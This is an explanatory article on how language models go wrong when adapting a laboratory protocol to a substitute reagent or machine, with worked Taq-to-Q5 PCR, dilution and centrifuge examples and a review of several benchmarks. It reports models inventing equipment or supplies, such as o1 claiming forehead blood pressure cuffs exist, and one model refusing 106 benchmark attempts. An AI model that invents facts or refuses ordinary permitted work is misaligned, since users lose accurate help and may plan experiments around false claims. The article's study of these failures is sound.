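# How language models fail when a laboratory protocol needs a different reagent or machine

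## What has to change when one reagent or machine is replaced?

A laboratory protocol gives the written steps of an experiment in order, with the materials, amounts, times and temperatures. Most common procedures have a standard protocol, the best-known published version, which recurs in papers, manuals and course notes. Scientists rarely run a protocol exactly as written. A chemical may be out of stock, or the laboratory may own a different machine, so somebody has to work out what else must change. Scientists now ask large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The models can draw on a great deal of biology but still get the answer wrong in a few recognisable ways: they go back to the standard protocol, leave later steps unadjusted, give wrong instructions for the new equipment, or list supplies that don't exist.

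Judging such an answer takes a little vocabulary. A reagent is any chemical, enzyme, buffer or kit that an experiment uses up; a centrifuge is equipment, because it is still there afterwards. A buffer is a solution that holds acidity steady and often supplies the salts an enzyme needs as well. A stock solution is a concentrated solution that a laboratory keeps on the shelf and dilutes on the day. Its label gives the strength either in moles per litre (M, or mM for thousandths) or as a multiple of working strength, so that a "10X" buffer needs a tenfold dilution. Dilution leaves the amount of dissolved substance unchanged, which gives the formula that biologists use most:

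stock concentration × stock volume = final concentration × final volume

Even switching to a different concentration of the same reagent, one of the smallest substitutions possible, changes two volumes in a protocol. Thermo Fisher's instructions for a common DNA-copying enzyme, *Taq DNA Polymerase, recombinant*, call for 1.5 µl of 50 mM magnesium chloride stock in a 50 µl reaction, which gives 1.5 mM. If the laboratory has only a 25 mM stock, the strength given in a rival maker's instructions, Watchmaker Genomics' *Taq DNA Polymerase* (2023), the reaction needs 3 µl of stock and 1.5 µl less water to keep the total at 50 µl. Adding only 1.5 µl of the weaker stock would give 0.75 mM, half the intended concentration.

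### Why laboratories substitute

Scientists replace reagents and machines mostly for practical reasons. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes scientists getting a published protocol to work by trial and error, adjusting it for other instruments, swapping in reagents they already have, and tuning times and concentrations. Singhal has a commercial interest in the subject as president of Benchling, whose software laboratories use for bench work, but few biologists would dispute the description. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) also list available reagents and access to instruments among the limits on real work in *BenchBench-Protocol*, a test built from changes that scientists made to published protocols.

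The available numbers come from *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021), which describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers without changing anything. None of the papers described its experiment fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors. Even an experiment that needed few clarifications lacked catalogue numbers for its reagents, and one request for details got the reply "a standard procedure was used." For 70% of the experiments, the team had to ask the original authors for key material that no company or repository could supply. In one case the legal paperwork for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, took more than a year, and the team rebuilt the plasmid instead.

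Once the lab work began, 67% of the peer-reviewed protocols that the team started needed modifications, such as a new antibody concentration, a different reagent source or a different instrument. The experiments were difficult, and the team made many of the changes because a step failed even with the specified reagents. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often laboratories swap one enzyme for another. It does suggest that even researchers who have committed to following a protocol as written usually have to change it.

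### Four demands on a substitution

A substitution replaces a reagent or piece of equipment named in a protocol with another. Four things make it sound.

The adapted protocol must satisfy the stated constraint, which is the limit the user gives, such as "we have no plate washer" or "we only have a 25 mM stock". An answer can mention the limit in its first line and still require the missing item six steps later. *Reversion* means answering with the standard protocol, or part of it, when a stated constraint rules it out.

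The replacement must also do the same job, and that job depends on the rest of the protocol. For example, New England Biolabs (NEB) sells Q5, a high-accuracy enzyme that works well for most DNA copying. But Q5 cannot build uracil into DNA, and NEB advises against using it with primers or templates that contain uracil. An answer that proposes Q5 for an experiment involving uracil therefore contains an *unsuitable substitute*.

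Most of the work comes after the substitution itself. A downstream dependency is a later amount, time, temperature, buffer or step whose right value depends on an earlier choice. When that choice changes, every dependency has to be checked again, though some will not need to change. *Propagation failure* means making the substitution but leaving a dependency at its old value, like the 1.5 µl of magnesium above. It is harder to spot than reversion because the answer visibly includes the substitution the user asked for.

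Finally, an answer should avoid *invented availability*, which is any unsupported claim that a product, catalogue number, pack size, stock item or machine function exists or is at hand. Even an ordinary instruction can contain such a claim. "Use the buffer that comes with the enzyme" is correct for the Taq that NEB sells with its buffer, but wrong for the kits from Watchmaker Genomics, which contain neither the buffer nor the magnesium chloride. An answer can propose a purchase or tell the user to check the box first, but it should not state a guess as a fact, because the user may plan a day's work around it.

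### One enzyme swapped for another

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. The yourgenome page *What is PCR (polymerase chain reaction)?* lists five core ingredients: the template DNA, primers (short strands that bind on either side of the stretch), the nucleotides from which new DNA is built, a polymerase enzyme that builds it, and a buffer. A programmable heating block, called a thermocycler, repeats three steps about 25 to 35 times. High heat separates the template's two strands (denaturation), a lower temperature lets the primers bind (annealing), and a temperature that suits the enzyme lets it copy the DNA (extension).

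Suppose a protocol uses Taq, the classic PCR enzyme, to copy a fragment of 3 kilobases (kb), or 3,000 DNA letters. The next step inserts the fragment into a plasmid by TA cloning. The laboratory has run out of Taq but has Q5, a high-fidelity enzyme. Q5 appears to be an upgrade because it proofreads as it copies, and NEB puts its accuracy at about 280 times that of Taq.

The values below come from NEB's instructions for Taq and Q5. NEB makes both products, so the differences are unlikely to be only a matter of house style. The water volumes assume 1 µl of template. An explanation of the annealing rules follows the values.

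| In a 50 µl reaction | Taq | Q5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 5 µl of 10X | 10 µl of 5X |
| Magnesium supplied by the buffer | 1.5 mM | 2.0 mM |
| Each primer, from a 10 µM stock | 1 µl | 2.5 µl |
| Nucleotides, from a 10 mM stock | 1 µl | 1 µl |
| Enzyme | 0.25 µl (1.25 units) | 0.5 µl (1 unit) |
| Water | 40.75 µl | 32.5 µl |
| Denaturation in each cycle | 95°C, 15–30 s | 98°C, 5–10 s |
| Annealing temperature | about 5°C below primer Tm | about 3°C above the lower primer Tm |
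| Extension for 3 kb | 68°C, 3 min | 72°C, 60–90 s |
| Final extension | 68°C, 5 min | 72°C, 2 min |
| Ends of the product | single A overhang | blunt |

Only the template and nucleotides keep their old volumes. The buffer volume is the easiest to get wrong. Someone who switches to the new buffer but still adds 5 µl ends up with buffer at half strength and 1.0 mM magnesium, while Q5 works best at 2.0 mM.

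Annealing temperature depends on the primers' melting temperature, or Tm, at which half of the primer molecules have separated from their matching strands. NEB's *Why is Tm Important in Primer Design?* gives the usual advice for Taq, which is to anneal five degrees below the Tm. For Q5, NEB's *PCR Using Q5® High-Fidelity DNA Polymerase (M0491)* (2013) recommended three degrees above the Tm of the lower-melting primer. If both primers melt at 60°C, replacing Taq with Q5 raises the setting from 55°C to 63°C. The eight-degree increase is only a guide, because Tm varies with the salts in the buffer, and NEB now sends users to an online calculator that takes the enzyme and buffer as inputs. But the setting reliably goes up. At the old temperature, the primers can bind to imperfect matches, and the reaction may copy the wrong stretches of DNA along with the right one. Many primer pairs would still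 work, as NEB says that a wide range of temperatures is often suitable.

The extension time depends on the polymerase. For a 3 kb fragment, Taq needs about three minutes, at a minute per kilobase, while Q5 needs 60 to 90 seconds, at 20 to 30 seconds per kilobase. (For a simple template such as a plasmid, NEB allows 10 seconds per kilobase.) NEB's *Important Tips for Q5 Polymerase* includes a warning against exceeding one minute per kilobase, so a Taq protocol switched to Q5 without adjustment is exactly at that limit. The longer extension wastes 45 to 60 minutes over 30 cycles but probably won't ruin the reaction. Leaving the time unchanged is a more serious problem when Taq replaces Q5. In 60 to 90 seconds, Taq can copy only 1 to 1.5 kb of the 3 kb fragment, and the full-length product may never appear.

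Other high-fidelity enzymes follow much the same pattern. Thermo Fisher's *Phusion High-Fidelity DNA Polymerases* lists denaturation at 98°C, extension at 15 to 30 seconds per kilobase, the same one-minute ceiling and blunt ends. The annealing rule differs slightly. According to Thermo Fisher's *Important instructions on calculating PCR annealing temperatures*, one adds three degrees to the lower Tm only for primers longer than 20 letters, and a newer version of the enzyme, Phusion Plus, needs no calculation at all. Knowing that a tube holds "a high-fidelity polymerase" is therefore enough to set most of these values, but the rest, such as the annealing temperature, have to come from the instructions for that particular product.

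The difference in the last row of the table does the most harm. Taq leaves a single extra A, one of the four DNA letters, at the end of each strand it makes. TA cloning depends on this extra A because it pairs with a single T at each end of the opened plasmid. Proofreading enzymes remove the extra A, so cloning their products directly into a TA plasmid has a very low success rate, as Thermo Fisher's *PCR Cloning Considerations* explains. The problem doesn't show at the PCR stage, where the reaction works and a gel shows a clean band at 3 kb. It shows when the bacterial colonies grow. The plasmid carries a gene that turns colonies blue unless an inserted fragment interrupts it, and Thermo Fisher's *TOPO™ TA Cloning™ Kit for Subcloning* describes the symptom as a plate of mostly blue colonies with very few white ones.

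One solution is to switch to a plasmid that accepts blunt ends, which NEB recommends. The other is to add the missing A's after the PCR. Thermo Fisher advises adding 0.7 to 1 unit of Taq straight to the finished reaction and holding it at 72°C for 8 to 10 minutes, and says there is no need to remove the proofreading enzyme first. NEB advises purifying the DNA first, because leftover Q5 will remove the new A's. NEB's advice is specific to Q5, while Thermo Fisher is discussing proofreading enzymes in general and says only that enough of the product will keep its overhang. The extra clean-up is therefore worth doing with Q5. It should be done before the A's are added, because gel purification can remove them.

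But the laboratory made the swap because it ran out of Taq, and the most common way to add the missing A uses Taq. An answer that recommends this fix correctly accounts for the swap's effect on a later step but relies on the enzyme that was replaced. NEB names another enzyme that can add the A, Klenow exo⁻, and the blunt-end plasmid remains an option. Only the user knows whether the laboratory has either, so a good answer would include that question.

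### Two calculations that go wrong quietly

Some substitutions hide behind a shared name. Magnesium chloride comes as an anhydrous salt, with no water in its crystals, and as a hexahydrate, which holds six water molecules for every unit of salt. The water adds weight and no magnesium. Metabolic Engineering Group CBMA, a research laboratory, lists 95.211 grams per mole for the anhydrous form and 203.31 for the hexahydrate. The mass to weigh out is concentration × volume × grams per mole, so 100 mL of a 1 M stock needs

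- anhydrous: 1 × 0.1 × 95.21 = 9.52 g
- hexahydrate: 1 × 0.1 × 203.3 = 20.33 g

Suppose a protocol specifies 9.52 g of anhydrous magnesium chloride for 100 mL of a 1 M solution, but the bottle on the shelf is the hexahydrate. The same mass of hexahydrate contains only 9.52 / 203.3 = 0.047 moles, so the solution labelled 1 M is actually about 0.47 M. A twentyfold dilution then makes a "50 mM" stock that is really about 23 mM, and 1.5 µl of that in a 50 µl PCR gives 0.70 mM magnesium instead of the intended 1.5 mM. The opposite mistake, weighing out 20.33 g of the anhydrous salt, gives a stock of about 2.1 M. The water in the crystals needs no separate correction if one dissolves the salt in less than the full volume and then tops up to the mark.

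Merck's *Magnesium chloride solution* is a ready-made 1.00 M liquid, so a laboratory that uses it does not need to weigh the reagent and has to remove the weighing step from the protocol.

The centrifuge example has the same shape. A centrifuge spins tubes so that solids collect at the bottom, and what matters to the sample is the force on it, called relative centrifugal force (RCF), in multiples of gravity. Many protocols and many machines give only revolutions per minute (rpm). Pierce Biotechnology's *Tech Tip #40* contains the conversion, with r as the distance in centimetres from the centre of the rotor to the sample:

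RCF = 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × r × rpm²

A rotor with a 10 cm radius produces about 18,900 × g at 13,000 rpm. A 7 cm rotor at the same speed produces about 13,200 × g, a 30% loss that the display doesn't show. Restoring the original force requires multiplying the speed by the square root of 10/7, which gives about 15,500 rpm. Eppendorf's *Basics in Centrifugation* gives a similar example in which two rotors at 14,000 rpm produce 13,100 × g and 20,817 × g. The company advises matching the force, even if the speeds differ.

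How much this matters depends on the step. For routine pelleting of cells or debris, Pierce Biotechnology considers the exact speed and time uncritical as long as they are sufficient, and many protocols specify only "high speed for 1 minute". Where the force does matter, the centrifuge may not reach 15,500 rpm. Pierce's conversion table for common microcentrifuge rotors stops at 14,000 rpm, where a rotor with a 7 cm radius gives about 15,300 × g. A longer spin can make up for the lower speed, roughly a quarter longer if the tubes sit at a similar angle. A model that answers only "15,500 rpm" has done the arithmetic correctly but may have invented a setting the machine doesn't have.

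Safety evaluators measure this kind of skill because it is part of the general research ability they try to track as models improve. *LifeSciBench*, an OpenAI benchmark (Liu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), places protocol design and optimization within one of seven broad kinds of research work, alongside handling evidence and analysing data.

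## How well do current models adapt protocols that scientists really changed?

In August 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues gave nine language models 149 questions drawn from changes that scientists had made to published protocols. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available points, and the other eight earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The test, BenchBench-Protocol, resembles everyday substitution more closely than tests in which researchers plant a mistake in a sound protocol for a model to find. But most of its questions are not mainly about substitution, and the 59.2% score needs careful interpretation.

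### From a scientist's edit to a test question

For each task, the team at Benchling compared a published protocol with the version that a scientist had modified on the company's platform. The differences show what the scientist changed and what had to change later in the protocol as a result. The team used these differences to write a question, worded as a scientist would ask it of a language model, and a rubric listing the points a good answer must contain.

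At least two scientists, each with a PhD in a relevant field and at least three years of experience, then reviewed each task independently. The team kept a task only if it earned one of the top two ratings for the relevance and soundness of the question, the accuracy of the rubric and overall quality. The 149 remaining tasks come from 96 protocols. The largest groups cover protein biochemistry and purification (32 tasks), cell culture (27), and molecular biology and cloning, which includes PCR (26). Only four tasks concern the preparation of media and reagents, the category that would include a mix-up between two forms of magnesium chloride.

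The team worked from real edits, so nobody had to guess what laboratories change. But each edit records one scientist's solution, which may depend partly on what was available in the laboratory that day. *K-Bench* (2026), which describes a test based on real requests to a scientific AI agent, notes that both tests gain realism but lose a clean answer key. Singhal also mentions the work of separating a scientist's idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning. The expert review should have caught the worst cases, but a model that proposes a different, workable replacement could still lose points.

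### What a rubric score measures

Each model received the question, the published protocol and access to web search, and wrote a single answer. It made ten attempts at every question, at the highest reasoning setting available. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that was also one of the nine contestants, served as the model grader, meaning that it scored the other models' answers as well as its own. It looked at one rubric item at a time and gave 0 for a miss, 1 for partial credit or 2 for full credit. The team chose such a coarse scale because it makes a model's grading more stable. Each item also has a weight for its importance, so that

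score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of (weight × 2)

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the user has run out of Taq, wants to copy the 3 kb fragment with Q5, and still plans to put it into a TA plasmid. Two answers might earn these marks:

| What the answer must contain | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 buffer, 10 µl of the 5X stock | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Annealing temperature raised to about 63°C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
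| Extension cut to 60–90 s | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A way to clone the blunt product without Taq | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Weighted points, out of 16** | | **10** | **10** |

Both answers score 62.5%. Answer A gets every PCR setting right but never mentions that the fragment lacks an A overhang, so the cloning fails and the plate shows mostly blue colonies. Answer B recommends Q5's own buffer and a new annealing temperature without giving figures, and it leaves the extension at three minutes. But it moves the fragment to a blunt-end plasmid, and the user can find the missing figures in the Q5 instructions, so the experiment will probably work.

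A heavier weight on the last item would separate the two answers. But in a weighted average, good work on minor steps would still make up for part of a fatal omission. So a score of 59.2% does not mean that 59% of the adapted protocols would work. The true share could be higher or much lower, depending on which points the answers missed.

### The results

All figures in the table are percentages. "Best of ten" is a model's highest score among its ten answers to each question, averaged across questions. The last column gives the share of attempts that produced no valid answer, which the team scored as zero.

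| Model | Average score | Best of ten | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2 | 75.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1 | 57.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7 | 62.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 57.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 | 52.7 | 0 |
| Inkling | 39.4 | 54.1 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9 | 53.3 | 0.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9 | 54.9 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1 | 47.6 | 7.1 |

Opus 5's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 56.8% to 61.5%. Some of the other gaps have little to do with biology. GLM 5.2 made formatting errors in about one in eight answers, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of its 1,490 attempts. When only valid answers are counted, GLM 5.2's score rises to about 42%, and Kimi K3 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

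The best-of-ten figures were calculated by using the rubric to pick the best of ten answers. A scientist at the bench has no rubric, so Sivakumar and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound. They may also be slightly too high because the highest of ten marks will sometimes be one where the grader was generous. Still, the 16-point gain for Opus 5 suggests that it loses many points because its answers vary in quality from one try to the next. The remaining quarter is more worrying, because even the best of the ten answers usually left something out.

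Kimi K3 gains more from repetition than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When the team read the answers, it found that Sol was more consistent and followed exact protocol constraints more closely, while Kimi K3 gave some weaker answers and some more complete ones. This hints that models differ in how readily they revert to a standard protocol, but the team did not count how often either model broke a constraint.

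The account of the failures is also informal. Models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse when a question required tacit knowledge, which experienced scientists have but seldom write down, or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best. The team suggests that this may explain the weaker results on troubleshooting and adaptation. In Singhal's examples, models accepted a measurement without considering calibration, treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

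Models could plausibly show these weaknesses in substitution too. For instance, a laboratory that borrows a different instrument may need to calibrate it before its readings are reliable. But a rubric based on one scientist's edit is most likely to penalise a reasonable alternative on questions about the "best" approach, so part of the apparent lack of tacit knowledge could be disagreement over taste.

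More encouragingly, all nine models did best in molecular biology and cloning, the field in which someone would swap one PCR enzyme for another. Opus 5 scored 64.0% there. This comparison excludes three fields with four or fewer tasks each. The margins are small, however, and the team concludes that the models differ more in overall performance than in what they are good at.

### How much of the score concerns substitution?

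The team labelled each task by its main intent, the kind of work that carries the most weight in its rubric. The four largest groups are auditing a plan (38 tasks), interpreting a measurement or result (35), troubleshooting (29) and recordkeeping (23). Only 14 tasks, or 9.4%, are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure. Another six are mainly calculations, such as working out a new stock volume.

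Some of those 14 tasks may involve no substitution, because the category covers changes of goal, sample type and scale as well as changes of reagent. A plan-auditing question could also easily depend on a swapped reagent. The number of tasks that test substitution might therefore be smaller than 14 or much larger.

Fourteen tasks would in any case give only a rough estimate. The benchmark has 14 microbiology tasks, for example, and Opus 5's confidence interval on them runs from 53.5% to 64.1%, more than twice as wide as its interval for the whole test. A sample of that size can show that Opus 5 is ahead of most other models, but not whether a model is five points better or worse at substitution than at everything else.

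The main problem with BenchBench-Protocol, which a larger sample would not solve, is that its score combines different kinds of error. A model can lose the same two points by going back to the missing reagent, choosing an unsuitable substitute, leaving a later step at its old value or making up a catalogue number. A laboratory would guard against each of these errors differently, but the benchmark does not report a separate rate for any of them.

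The test conditions also differ from ordinary use in ways that could lower or raise the scores. The team chose difficult tasks and warns that the scores may not reflect performance on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. Models also had to answer in one turn. When a user has run out of Taq, a good reply might be to ask whether there is any Klenow exo⁻ in the freezer, but the test gave models no chance to receive an answer. Both choices probably make the scores lower than they would be for a simple swap. On the other hand, every model ran at its highest reasoning setting with unlimited web search, while many scientists will use a cheaper default.

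Opus 5 would probably score higher than 59.2% on a swap as common as Taq to Q5. It is harder to judge how far the model falls short of a human expert, because the team did not ask any scientists to take the test. Reviewers checked that the questions were answerable, but this does not show that a working biologist would score, say, 90%. Experts writing a single answer without seeing the rubric might also miss a fair number of its points.

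### The grader and the company behind the test

The scores also depend on which model grades the answers. The team had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks under the same instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra had given Opus 5's answers 55.0% on those tasks, and Opus 5 gave them 65.6%. Opus 5 also gave every other model a higher score than Terra had, and the average rise across all nine models was 5.7 points. Sivakumar and colleagues write in their main text that they found no significant differences between the two graders. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where the confidence interval for every model's rise lies entirely above zero.

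The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one step on the three-point scale. The ranking of the models barely changed between graders, with only two pairs of neighbours near the bottom swapping places. It is therefore reasonable to trust the order of the models more than their absolute scores.

Opus 5 gained more than any other model when it graded its own work. It may favour answers written in its own style, or its answers may contain more near misses, which a lenient grader accepts as correct. Human experts' marks on the same answers could help show which explanation is right, but the paper reports none.

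A model's scores can differ considerably between tests that sound alike. Anthropic assessed Opus 5 on a set of tasks in which a model extends an online protocol in new directions. Opus 5 scored 78.4%, about 19 points higher than on BenchBench-Protocol, although Benchling created both sets of tasks.

Benchling has a commercial interest in AI agents as well as laboratory software. *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company launched its own agents two weeks after the benchmark. Nicholas Larus-Stone, who leads Benchling's AI work and co-authored the benchmark, told Buntz that language models can work in the laboratory with a human involved and "the right harness", the software that connects a model to data and tools and controls what it does. BenchBench-Protocol tests models without a harness, so modest scores help Benchling sell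 its own. Larus-Stone acknowledged this limit and added that the benchmark contains "only one type of question".

Benchling's ties to AI developers matter more for the ranking. A Claude model came first, and a Benchling press release describes a partnership that connects the company's software to Claude. Biased grading is unlikely to explain the result, since an OpenAI model did the grading. Training is a more plausible explanation, because a model that had practised on similar material would have an advantage. Larus-Stone told Buntz that Benchling works with several leading AI developers, which he did not name, to improve their models on laboratory tasks.

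Anthropic's own results are compatible with this. Opus 5 beat another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, by ten points on the tasks that Benchling created, but trailed it by more than five on a test of finding and fixing errors in protocols. Opus 5 might equally be better at extending protocols than at repairing them. The benchmark's method is sensible and the paper sets out most of its weaknesses, but a repeat by a group with no stake in the result would be more useful than more precise scores.

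### Questions that experts wrote from scratch

For *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI had 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience write 750 tasks across the life sciences. The rubrics are much more detailed, with about 25 items per task, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the time. Its average is close to Opus 5's score on BenchBench-Protocol, but the two tests are too different to use GPT-Rosalind's results to estimate a pass rate for Opus 5. The results do show how far an average rubric score can exceed the share of answers that are complete enough to use.

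The results are lower still in the areas nearest to substitution. In *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 30.7% of the time on design and optimization, which includes protocols, and 14.8% on tasks with a numerical answer. OpenAI notes that strict marking of exact answers may explain some of the gap. On 109 tasks, the model earned at least half the points but passed fewer than one attempt in five. OpenAI's explanations include missed constraints and incomplete calculations. A missed constraint could be a reversion, and an incomplete calculation could leave a later volume at its old value, but OpenAI does not count these errors separately either.

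The two tests have different weaknesses. The experts who wrote for *LifeSciBench* chose problems that they considered realistic, but these may not match the changes a laboratory has to make when a reagent runs out or a machine breaks. The design category also mixes protocols with molecules, DNA constructs and screening strategies, so its pass rate is weak evidence of how well models handle a swapped reagent. OpenAI built both the test and several of the models tested, as the preprint acknowledges. The preprint also describes checking the automated grader against human experts but doesn't report how closely they agreed. BenchBench-Protocol has more realistic changes and publishes its comparison of graders, but it has no pass mark, so readers can't tell how many answers were good enough to follow. Neither team tried the answers in a laboratory, where Answer A's blue colonies would have appeared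 within a couple of days.

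## Why do models return to the standard protocol when told they cannot use it?

Neither BenchBench-Protocol nor *LifeSciBench* separately counts how often models return to the standard protocol. Most of the evidence on this behavior comes from outside the laboratory, from puzzles, riddles and medical cases that look familiar but have one decisive detail changed.

### What reversion looks like

Reversion is easy to spot when an answer repeats the whole standard protocol, but harder when it repeats only part of it. One example is the laboratory that has run out of Taq, has Q5 and wants to clone a 3 kb fragment. The faulty answers below are invented examples, not real model output.

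The forbidden reagent may reappear in a later step. One answer correctly uses Q5 for the PCR and moves the fragment into a blunt-end plasmid, but then uses Taq in a quick PCR to find the colonies that carry the fragment. Many laboratories use Taq for this check because it is cheap and accuracy hardly matters. The user may not notice the problem until the plate of colonies is ready to test.

In another answer, the model begins by recommending Q5 because there is no Taq, but then lists 0.25 µl of Taq and 5 µl of Taq's 10X buffer among the reagents. If it had listed Q5 but kept Taq's three-minute extension, the error would have been a propagation failure instead.

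A model can also return to the standard protocol by treating the constraint as the user's mistake. For example, it might give that protocol on the grounds that a reaction needs only 0.25 µl of Taq and the tube probably holds enough. It would be reasonable to ask instead whether the freezer contains a ready-made PCR mix with Taq in it, since people forget about such mixes and a question leaves the decision to the user.

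### Few measurements from the laboratory

Few studies directly measure reversion in laboratory or chemistry work. Scattered cases have been reported, such as robot protocols that did not follow an instruction on the number of thermocycling steps, but they don't show how often models revert when given an ordinary substitution.

Models may return to the standard protocol because they fill gaps in their instructions without asking the scientist. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an AI agent for automated laboratories, most of whose errors came from making assumptions instead of asking. In one protocol, it assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. In a colour-mixing experiment, it chose arbitrarily whether the mixing settings could vary continuously or only in steps. Nothing suggests that the scientist had ruled those choices out, so these errors were not reversions and are only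 indirect evidence for this explanation.

### Famous puzzles with one condition changed

The nearest controlled evidence is ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 maths problems and 80 logic puzzles. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the set by changing a condition in well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one famous puzzle, a hotel with infinitely many rooms is full, and every guest has to move along to make room for a new one. The altered version describes a parking garage with infinitely many spaces that is only partly full, so the attendant can just send the new car to an empty space.

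The team wanted to see how reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate thinking before they answer, would cope. They compared these models with ones that answer more directly, in several cases the same model with its thinking switched off.

A wrong answer alone would not show reversion, because the model might have misread the question. The team therefore used a measure called p-pass@1, which counts accuracy only where the model appeared to understand the changed condition:

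p-pass@1 = correct answers that show understanding ÷ all answers that show understanding

If 80 of 100 answers show understanding and 40 of those 80 are correct, the score is 50%, regardless of the other 20. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether an answer showed understanding by checking the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning for any part that resembled the correct solution. This standard is loose, so some answers may have passed without really understanding the condition.

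The table gives results for the 80 puzzles, in percent. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, and only R1 was trained for long reasoning.

| Model | p-pass@1, thinking off | p-pass@1, thinking on | All answers correct, off | All answers correct, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2 | 38.5 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 | 38.3 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 66.2 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
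| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

Thinking almost halved the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight Chinese model, but barely changed the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long thinking therefore doesn't necessarily make a model return to the standard protocol.

The size of the fall also depends on the measure. With thinking off, Qwen3-235B missed the condition more often, and p-pass@1 excludes those failures. When all answers count, its fall shrinks from about 36 points to 27, and DeepSeek's from about 14 to three. The second pair of columns, which counts all answers, is the relevant one for a laboratory, because a protocol that violates a constraint is no better if the model overlooked the constraint than if it understood and ignored it.

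The maths results are mostly similar but deserve less weight. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,100 altered problems, and a stronger model and a human checker cut them to 84, but some flawed problems remained. The paper prints six of the problems with their answers, and at least two of the answers are wrong. One problem asks when (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) equals 2, and the answer key includes x = −1, which makes the fraction 0/0. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of an expression that can be as small as 1/84. A model that solved either problem correctly would be marked wrong, so some careful reasoning may have been counted as rigidity.

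### How the reasoning drifts back

Jang and colleagues also looked at where the reasoning went wrong. They split each model's written thinking into paragraphs and used a text-similarity tool to compare each paragraph with the solutions to the famous problem and the altered problem. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the solution to the famous problem.

Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In wrong answers, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on. This is consistent with language models starting on the altered problem and drifting back to the famous one. The measure is crude because a paragraph that describes the famous solution in order to reject it would probably count as contaminated. It would also work poorly on the PCR example, since correct protocols for Taq and Q5 share most of their wording.

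The team found three recurring patterns in the contaminated reasoning:

- *Interpretation overload* means that a model keeps reinterpreting the question instead of accepting its plain meaning. In an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One model took this to mean temporarily infertile and went back to the familiar growing sequence. In the same way, a model might read "we have no Taq" as a shortage of one special version of Taq.
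- *Input distrust* means that a model puts the unusual condition down to a typo or a translation error. One question stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. The invented answer that doubts the empty Taq tube makes the same move.
- *Partial instruction attention* means that a model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones. A user who mentions the missing Taq early in a long message and ends by asking for a cloning plan could get a good plan that needs Taq.

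Distrust doesn't seem to be the main problem, because telling the model that the question contains no mistakes helped only partly. The team tried three such hints with Qwen3-32B and measured p-pass@1, the share of correct answers among those that showed understanding of the problem. On altered problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, the best hint raised this from 33.3% to 45.3%. The model scored about the same with thinking off and no hint.

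Stopping the model's thinking after 2,000 tokens (word fragments) helped more, raising its score on the altered AIME problems to 53.7%. But the same limit cut its score on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. Less thinking was not always better on altered problems either. On the other group of altered maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 39.1% at its lowest effort setting and 51.8% at its middle setting.

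Scientists who need to substitute a reagent or machine can't rely on a short thinking budget either, because a model that stops reasoning early may respect the constraint but get the later adjustments wrong.

### Patients who don't fit the pattern

Medicine is a closer comparison to laboratory work, because doctors also have to adapt standard practice to each case. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a drug that prevents clotting, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible.

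Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 50%, so training for long reasoning made little difference here. In a question about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 chose the usual response of measuring again, and justified it by falsely claiming that special cuffs can take blood pressure on the forehead. A model could make the same error with a laboratory protocol, keeping a standard step by inventing equipment that would make it possible.

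The questions are strange, and Kim and colleagues did not also test the models on ordinary versions, so a wrong answer could come from habit or from the difficulty of the question. Most of the physicians got 20 of the 100 questions wrong, which suggests that difficulty played some part. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that expert review does not prove that the questions measure fixed thinking.

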